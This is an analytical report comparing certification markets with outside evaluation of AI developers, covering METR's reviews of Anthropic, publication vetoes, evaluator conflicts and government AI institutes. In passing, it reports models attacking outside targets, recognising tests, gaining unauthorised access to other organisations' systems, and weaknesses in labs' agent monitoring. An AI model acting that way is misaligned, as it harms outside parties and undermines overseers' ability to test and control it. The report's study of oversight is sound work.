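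Competition can make the problem worse. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State, where the government fixes the price. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Since 93% of cars already passed, that increase amounts to about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Nearby competitors had no such effect on stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and utilities. This suggests that fear of losing customers caused the leniency.

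New York's tests used each car's onboard computer, which leaves inspectors less discretion than a tailpipe test. Inspectors can still erase the stored fault codes or plug the equipment into a cleaner car of the same model. Bennett and colleagues cite a case in Atlanta in which inspectors used the second method to pass 1,400 defective vehicles within five months, giving the owners genuine certificates based on tests of other cars.

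The effect in New York may have been small because stations there already faced a lot of competition. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) analyzes more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles in Chile, where many towns had only one inspection company until the government licensed another. A new competitor raised the pass rate at existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate on the smog test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. Nearby monitors recorded about 20% more air pollution.

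The largest change came when a monopoly gained its first competitor, and further competitors added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they found clear signs of cheating but almost no effect of competition. A small effect in a crowded market can mean that nearly everyone is already lenient.

Barahona and colleagues recommend either choosing one inspection company per market by public tender or assigning drivers to stations. The first option is compatible with Lizzeri's finding that a single certifier can reveal almost nothing, because Lizzeri's certifier chooses what to disclose, whereas Chile's government sets the test and can revoke an operator's licence.

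Lenient inspection of safety faults had no detectable effect on road accidents in Chile. Drivers have their own reasons to repair bad brakes or drive more carefully, but few have such a reason to fix a dirty exhaust. This suggests that customers of a certified AI product will press for accurate checks of faults that hurt them, such as leaked data or wrong answers. They have much less reason to demand a strict test of whether the model could help somebody else build a weapon.

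### Who pays the factory auditor

Large clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, underpayment, blocked fire exits and similar violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, examined 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

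Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and accounted for violations tending to fall from one audit to the next, so better factories are unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, who paid was not randomly assigned, and the data include only the violations that auditors wrote down.

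These effects are much smaller than the false reporting in Gujarat. Part of the reason may be that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had little say in the audit and could not easily choose a lenient auditor. Training also made a difference. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses would report about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two, a bigger difference than who paid.

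Announcing a visit made no statistically significant difference in this sample. Surprise visits probably matter more when a factory is deliberately hiding something, as Poly Implant Prothèse was.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received the implants before they were withdrawn from the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). PIP had been filling implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the gel it had declared.

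The implants carried the CE mark, which a medical device needs before a company can sell it in the European Union. For riskier devices, the maker must first satisfy a notified body, a certifier authorised by a member state. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that a notified body had to examine an implant's design, approve the maker's quality system and then monitor whether the maker followed it. It also had the power to make unannounced inspections.

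TÜV certified PIP's quality system but never tested an implant. TÜV Rheinland says in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that the rules required no more and that it was itself a victim of PIP's fraud. PIP gave its auditors complete paperwork for the declared gel and hid all signs of the undeclared one. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud, including fraud against TÜV.

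PIP went into liquidation, so patients sued its certifier, TÜV. One German patient, Schmitt, asked for €40,000. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017), she argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

Her case reached the European Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices (Mezher 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). But it also held that a notified body with evidence that a device may break the rules must take every step needed to meet its obligations (Wery 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*). The court left open whether a certifier that failed to do so would owe patients compensation, which depends on national law.

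National courts then reached opposite conclusions about the same certifier. By TÜV's count, German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, the last of which became final in 2023. Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the judgment in 2015, and the supreme court overturned that reversal in 2018. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled for the patients in a related case. According to the court's summary (justice.fr, 2021), for several years PIP had clearly bought too little gel from its only authorised supplier to fill the implants it made. In the court's view, TÜV would have had to investigate if it had noticed this, and surprise visits would have revealed the gel that PIP hid during the annual inspections.

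The French supreme court ruled again in May 2023. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the judges set aside all or part of the appeal courts' rulings and sent the dispute to a court in Lyon. The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the judges had confirmed the central finding, that TÜV failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. These accounts can both be true, because an appeal can succeed in part. Courts had already ordered compensation for some women by then. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported awards averaging €16,555 to a group of 13.

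The fraud was elaborate, and an honest certifier could have missed it. But the Aix court had a simple check in mind, which was to compare the gel bought with the implants made. TÜV had the power to look more closely, but it mostly examined what PIP chose to show it. The threat of lawsuits was also a weak deterrent, since patients in one country won compensation more than a decade after the scandal broke and patients in others won nothing.

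### Product testing at Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested electrical goods since 1894, and its mark is among the most trusted in the United States. Manufacturers choose whether to apply and pay UL themselves, as websites did with TRUSTe. Payment by the company being certified therefore does not always make a mark worthless, and the differences between UL and TRUSTe help explain why.

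UL tests the product itself. Its engineers overload, overheat and sometimes destroy samples to see whether they start a fire or give someone a shock, and they judge the results against a published standard. After approval, inspectors visit the factory without warning to check that its products still match the sample. A maker that swapped in a cheaper part, as PIP did with its gel, would risk being caught during one of these visits. A buyer can learn something from a pass even without the exact results, because a dangerous product has a real chance of failing.

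Fire insurers, who also lose money when UL is wrong because they pay for burnt buildings, backed the laboratory at the start. Retailers and building inspectors often insist on a recognised mark, and the federal workplace safety agency decides which laboratories it will recognise. UL has so many clients that no single manufacturer can threaten its income, but a run of fires in approved products would damage the mark for all of them. These conditions are close to those under which ratings are honest in Mathis and colleagues' model.

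The number of fires UL has prevented is hard to estimate because wiring, building codes and smoke alarms improved over the same period. The case for UL therefore rests more on how it works than on a measured comparison like Edelman's. UL has an easier task than an AI evaluator, because engineers have studied electrical fires for more than a century and know what to test for.

### What the marks on AI products cover

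AI companies often display ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 badges, and some have begun to display a newer mark called AIUC-1, but the three cover different things.

| Mark | What it covers | Who does the check | Who oversees the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | A certification company | A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, if the certifier has sought accreditation |
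| SOC 2 | A company's controls over the security of its systems and data, with privacy and other topics optional | A licensed accounting firm | Licensing boards and reviews by other accountants |
| AIUC-1 | The safeguards of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for a user), including technical tests | An approved audit firm | AIUC, the company that created the standard |

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor reads documents, interviews staff and checks whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The company defines the certificate's scope, which may be one product or department. Accreditation means another body has checked the certifier's competence and impartiality. Certifiers can operate without it, so customers can check the certificate for the accreditation body's name.

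PIP had this kind of certificate, which covers a management system. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing models before release, keeps the results and names a manager to review them. The auditor does not normally repeat the tests or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A management audit might show that OpenAI had a process for handling UK AISI's finding that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, but it would not have produced that finding.

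Such a certificate still has some value, because a company with orderly records is easier to investigate and someone who later suspects a problem will know where to look. PIP's purchase records were useful evidence in court, but they protected nobody before anyone examined them.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report, not a certificate, though companies often display it as a badge. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. Customers who want to know whether a chatbot company protects their files can ask for the Type 2 report and read the exceptions the accountant noted. The report doesn't cover whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice, which a model can do without any breach of data security.

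AIUC-1 comes closest to product testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the American accountants' institute that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and retests the agent every quarter. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in its growth, but she warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for a broader endorsement. Frequent retesting suits AI better than a three-year certificate because a developer can change a model or its instructions overnight.

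AIUC also offers insurance for AI agents, which could create an incentive like the one fire insurers had when they backed UL. An insurer that must pay when a certified agent leaks a customer's data has good reason to want a demanding test. But the incentive extends only to losses the policy covers, and a business is more likely to insure against its own losses than against a stranger's misuse of the underlying model.

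Even good product testing depends on the product behaving the same way in the laboratory as outside. A toaster cannot recognise a test, but Astra often showed awareness of Apollo's tests. A certifier that ran the same kind of test every quarter could therefore record a long series of passes without learning how the model behaves with real users.

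## Private evaluators of AI companies: access, payment and the right to publish

Unlike a certifier, which applies much the same standard to every client, a private evaluator can plan its work around one developer. If the developer agrees, the evaluator can examine training records, staff and internal arguments about safety as well as the finished model. This check can go much deeper than a certifier's, but the developer decides how far it goes. In a January 2026 survey of current practice, Brundage and colleagues found that AI companies reported little about their outside evaluations and kept contracts confidential. They also found that testing windows were short, most evaluators had only black-box access, and the arrangements depended on the developers' goodwill.

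A developer that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less time next year, or replace it, without publicly explaining why. Readers therefore have to look at the terms an evaluator worked under to judge how much credibility its name adds. Some of the best-documented terms are between Anthropic and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models.

### How METR's role at Anthropic grew

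METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate non-profit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Some people thought its work that year on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was an audit. METR replied that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements and without the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It also wanted to dispel the idea that it had an official role at every major developer and would warn the public if something were badly wrong. The developers may have gained credibility from these misunderstandings.

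METR later began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) listed the public and non-public evidence separately, so readers can see how much of it they could inspect.

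In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who work inside a developer on such terms are called embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the advantages are that they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff directly. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on this basis.

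Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes more of the terms. The team can use internal tools at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic gave up its power to block publication. It can still redact reports, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

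Around the same time, METR published two pieces of work it had done on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause serious harm by pursuing aims of their own. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) give details of how METR carried out the second project.

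| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November | Embedded access announced on 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could examine | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data on performance, computing power, staffing and AI use, plus about 15 interviews | Internal tools, with freedom to talk to staff |
| METR's effort | Three authors, who called the review "relatively lightweight" | The equivalent of 2.5 full-time people for 11 weeks | Six people |
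| Anthropic's power over the report | Veto, and redaction of any part | Redaction of any non-public information | No veto, and redaction only in preset categories |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Depends on future reports |
| What METR could disclose about redactions | It disclosed that there were none | Whether Anthropic had made any, and whether findings depended on them | Their general nature, and whether METR thought them justified |

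METR worked on the November assessment from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before Anthropic announced the embedded team, so the assessment is not the first product of the new arrangement. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic also had a much wider right to redact than the one it described in October, so the heavy cuts in November don't show how the narrower right will work.

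### What a veto does to the reports people can read

Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic removed nothing from their review and that none of their conclusions changed while the company checked it. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording. This is reassuring about that one review, but it doesn't show that the veto did no harm in general.

Suppose a developer arranges ten reviews and blocks the three harshest. The seven published reviews can each truthfully report that the developer made no redactions, but someone who reads them all will still get a flattering picture. Nothing in METR's statements suggests that Anthropic has blocked any of its reviews, but to rule out this kind of selection, readers would need a list of the reviews that were started as well as those that were finished.

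An open-ended veto may also influence a report before anyone exercises the veto. An evaluator who expects a fight over one paragraph might soften it in the first draft, without recording the change as a redaction. Outsiders don't see the drafts, so they can't compare them to detect the change.

A redaction right does less damage if the evaluator may disclose how the developer used it. In the November assessment, METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such disclosure can bring bad publicity to a developer that redacts too much. The business writer Markus Brinsa, for example, headlined his article on the assessment "Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted".

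### What METR found in the August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI is accelerating its research. Crossing it is meant as an early warning that models might soon improve faster than anyone can make them safe. Anthropic sets the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated version.

The public version of that August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a more detailed private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it was plausible that the overall acceleration had exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration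 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Anthropic's public sentence may have matched its central estimate, but it left readers more confident that the company was below the threshold than its own analysts were. Only someone with both versions could have noticed this, which makes it one of the clearest cases of an outside evaluator adding something the public report alone could not provide.

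METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR disagreed about the warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed already.

In May, METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of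 public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

This review is useful because METR judged separately whether a claim was true and whether the company had shown it to be true. An endorsement normally combines these judgements, and a logo on a system card could have conveyed only the first. METR also published two versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR recommended the original version. Without it, readers of the corrected report might never have learned what was wrong with the earlier report.

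In both cases, though, METR ended up agreeing with Anthropic on the question that mattered most, and two reviews are too few to show whether METR would ever declare a leading model too dangerous. METR may have been right to agree. Nobody has reported a catastrophe from these models, but that is weak evidence because both sides thought one very unlikely anyway.

### Trusting a conclusion without its evidence

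The November assessment put Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of its case rests largely on an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores on many benchmarks. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

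METR also tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica.

From the public figures alone, a careful reader might estimate a speed-up between 1.4 and 2 and remain unsure whether AI had caused it. METR reached a firmer conclusion because it had seen more evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as implying that the unpublished evidence was stronger than the published evidence. He notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration could continue. Readers who have only the public figures but accept METR's conclusion are relying on METR's reputation for the part those figures don't support.

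Relying on METR in this way is reasonable if it is competent and honest. Even then, other experts might have interpreted the redacted evidence differently, and the redactions prevented them from assessing it. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of what makes research faster could help a rival that cares less about safety. But a company would also want to hide the same information for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. It would help if a second evaluator read the full evidence and published its own interpretation, without revealing anything more to competitors.

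Anthropic may not have wanted to keep the main finding quiet, either. A doubling of the pace of progress alarms people who worry about safety, but an investor could take it as good news, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The finding is therefore only slightly more credible for being "bad news". METR's complaint about the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is more credible because Anthropic had nothing to gain from METR pointing out that its public wording was less candid than its private analysis.

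Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work. She concluded from their report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

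The order of events doesn't show that METR caused the announcement. Anthropic had had the private estimate since August. It also had forecasts of how a future model would perform, and it let METR examine them. METR may have hurried a decision that was coming anyway, or had no effect on it. Anthropic's stated reason is also compatible with its position in August, since a company can expect to cross a line that its current models haven't crossed.

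METR's report described the work of two or three people over one autumn, and they had to let Anthropic decide which non-public evidence they could publish. Press coverage simplified this arrangement. An Associated Press story, which Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), called METR an "independent monitoring group", which readers could easily take to mean that it observes Anthropic constantly.

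### Bargaining over the right to publish

While METR was finishing its assessment, more than one company was in dispute over publication terms. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises a Reuters report based on two people who knew about the negotiations. They said that until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside reviewers could publish. Both companies had recently promised not to restrict reviewers. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed.

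The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors. Proposals included having company staff watch the evaluators and forbidding evaluators to work at two developers at once. The second rule would protect secrets, but it would also prevent an evaluator from noticing that one company handled a risk much worse than another, and it would reduce the number of qualified evaluators available to each developer.

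The fear of leaks has some basis. In a security update of 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds the secrets of several leading developers is an attractive target, and a small non-profit has fewer defences than the companies it studies.

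Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms as those firms learned how its models worked. The claim about previous evaluators is hard to reconcile with the review that METR published a week later, over which Anthropic held a veto. The review probably dated from an earlier agreement. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic engaged them before the new terms existed and that they expect different terms for future work.

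OpenAI had also changed its position, or at least how it described it. Its contracts, according to extracts it published in 2025, required assessors to get written approval before publishing. In October 2026 it told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that reviewers could disclose when it had made large cuts. If its contracts now match that description, OpenAI's terms are closer to those of METR's November assessment than to those of the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked.

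OpenAI has also allowed unflattering findings about its internal controls to be published. On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had opened parts of its own monitoring to a METR employee for three weeks, with a similar result. The companies' customers could not have run these tests, which gave both companies specific problems to fix.

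Google is harder to compare because it did not name some of the outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro, so nobody could ask them about their contracts. In one joint project, however, Google worked on the same terms as its rivals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would deliberately cause harm. METR could test internal models and read their chain of thought. When it announced the results, METR explained that it wrote a private report for each company, and that each company then decided what non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

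METR added that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. A common procedure makes a refusal stand out, which separate contracts don't. If three developers agree to disclose a piece of evidence and the fourth refuses, the fourth can't easily argue that no responsible company would release it. But METR needed all four to agree to take part, which may have limited what it could ask for.

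### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

METR takes no fees from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms. Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess their alignment through Faculty, a specialist AI business. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which would average at least $400 million a year combined. By comparison, METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

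Money on that scale could relieve a shortage of funding for evaluators. The experiments in Gujarat suggested that auditors who earn too little will skip the measurements, and evaluating a leading AI model requires scarce experts and a lot of computing power. Accenture also knows how large organisations use AI in practice, which a research group may not.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic creates a conflict of interest. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The two companies also agreed to invest in a Claude "Center of Excellence" inside Accenture, where they would design new products together. Accenture offers its clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a cybersecurity platform that it launched with Anthropic. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was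 unsafe for some common business use, the finding would be awkward for their colleagues who work with Anthropic.

In its October update, Anthropic said that evaluators should have expertise and be independent, which means holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that Anthropic could hardly threaten its survival, but a partner there who runs a Claude practice still depends on Claude selling well.

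Accenture's other business ties give it conflicting incentives. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI only days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it does not need every customer to choose Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, backed by about $1.5 billion. Fortune (2026) described it as direct competition for the largest consulting firms. Accenture therefore evaluates Anthropic's models while selling them, selling a rival's product and possibly competing with Anthropic for clients. These ties do not show which way a biased report would lean, but they make it difficult to call Accenture independent.

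Anthropic acknowledged some of this, saying that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them. Stan's outlet, The Next Web, had earlier noted in a headline that Anthropic was paying the firm that would evaluate it and had itself said the system should not work this way.

Accenture's reports will be easier to interpret if the firm discloses whether its evaluators' pay or promotion depends on sales of Claude, and who at the firm can change their findings. It matters even more whether Accenture can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic told Reuters that it reviews and approves reports by firms new to the work. If that includes Accenture, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic has less freedom to publish than METR, which has no such sales partnerships.

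SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is another of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access is not enough and that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported. More evaluators would also reduce dependence on any one relationship, provided they don't all rely on the same tests.

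### Is METR independent enough?

Before METR had started work as an embedded evaluator, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not a meaningful check. Gyges's reasons were that METR has close personal and financial links to Anthropic, too few people to examine the company properly, and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw.

METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR's disclosure supports the basic point but doesn't specify how close the friendships are or whether the people concerned work on Anthropic. METR could settle part of this by publishing, for each report, which authors had such ties and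 whether anyone stepped aside.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not fully solve the problem either. Cain and colleagues found that people discount a biased adviser's advice too little even when they know of the conflict. In an experiment by Moore and colleagues, an imaginary client could sway auditors, so real friendships probably matter too. If so, METR's agreement that the catastrophic risk was low deserves less weight, but its criticism of the August report deserves more, because friends of Anthropic's staff had a reason to leave the wording unchallenged.

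Gyges contrasts METR's figure of about 35 employees with the thousands at Anthropic. The comparison is fair, though limited. The November assessment took 2.5 people 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year, and even six full-time evaluators can't follow everything that happens at a company that large.

The amount of material makes the problem worse. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a search through about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet during tests. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them. Reading those at one a minute would take a person about 77 working years, and Anthropic had Claude read them instead. METR, too, used most of the free computing it received for its November assessment to analyse data, so outside evaluators may increasingly depend on AI tools to check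 the companies that build those tools.

But even a small outside team can help bring important problems to light. The same search began because of METR. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which led them to a fourth incident before METR had found anything.

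One discovery of this kind can't show how often such discoveries happen, and the account comes from Anthropic itself. Outside help can also introduce dangers. All four incidents occurred in tests built by one outside partner, whose environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

The first of Gyges's two objections about money is that METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Bot Mutiny confirms that METR took no payment for the November assessment but did accept tokens. Gyges is right that tokens have a market value, possibly in the millions of dollars, but tokens used up in testing a model are closer to a laboratory lending its equipment than to a salary. They would create more dependence if METR came to rely on them for unrelated research. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably buy a good deal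 of ordinary model use, but it would still depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

The second objection concerns METR's donors, whom Gyges links to Anthropic's investors. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It once funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient but recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

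METR's own records show that it came out of the Alignment Research Center. Gyges speculates that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would receive it, but admits to having no proof. If the grant was part of the recent $71 million, it would be about 14% of the total, enough to matter to METR but not to control it.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain. An indirect financial interest can distort a judgement, as Kedia and colleagues found at Moody's. But people usually donate to AI safety groups because they think AI is dangerous, and they may prefer a warning to reassurance. METR's donors could have both motives. That possibility is a reason to want funders with no stake in any AI company, but it does not show that METR's reports favour Anthropic.

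Gyges ranks the evaluators' lack of authority last, though it may be the hardest objection to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. A bank can't remove its supervisor, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can remove METR if the relationship sours, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. The comparison is accurate about where the evaluators work but greatly overstates their power. Gyges also calls it a "malicious lie", but the article offers little evidence for that, and Amodei's essay presents the arrangement as a voluntary commitment.

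The terms Anthropic announced a month later address part of the criticism. METR can now publish without permission and can object in public to a redaction it considers unjustified. That gives it some leverage, because a public complaint would embarrass a company that has advertised its openness. But the terms don't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. A fixed term would help, as would requiring Anthropic to explain any early dismissal and guaranteeing that METR could publish what it had already found. Brundage and colleagues' concern about goodwill would then apply mainly at renewal, when Anthropic could still decide not to continue.

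## Government AI institutes as a source of credibility

Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, and METR relies on donors to keep operating. A government institute has public funding and the authority of the state, but in Britain and the United States it still needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

### How the institutes obtain models

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a taxpayer-funded part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute says it has studied more than 30 leading systems, and the UK government (2025) called the institute's testing team the largest at any government-backed AI body.

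The AI Safety Institute depends on developers for unreleased models and for versions without safeguards, and it lacks the capacity to test everything. In an early account of its methods, it said it chose models according to the risk that they had harmful capabilities, so officials probably thought that any model they picked might be dangerous.

According to the same document, leading AI companies had agreed on "a shared objective of supporting public trust in AI safety". They apparently hoped from the start that government testing would make people trust AI more.

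The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, and is also publicly funded. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, dates CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements provide for testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards.

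These summaries explain what CAISI may test. A reader who sees its name in a system card would also want to know who decides what CAISI publishes and whether a developer can withdraw after a bad result.

### What a government test does not certify

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has said repeatedly that it does not declare systems safe. In October 2024 it wrote that the science was "too nascent" for outside evaluations to work as a certification. Earlier that year techUK (2024), a trade association, explained that the institute intended its tests to give early warning of harm, not to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". The institute is not a regulator, so developers decide whether to release a model.

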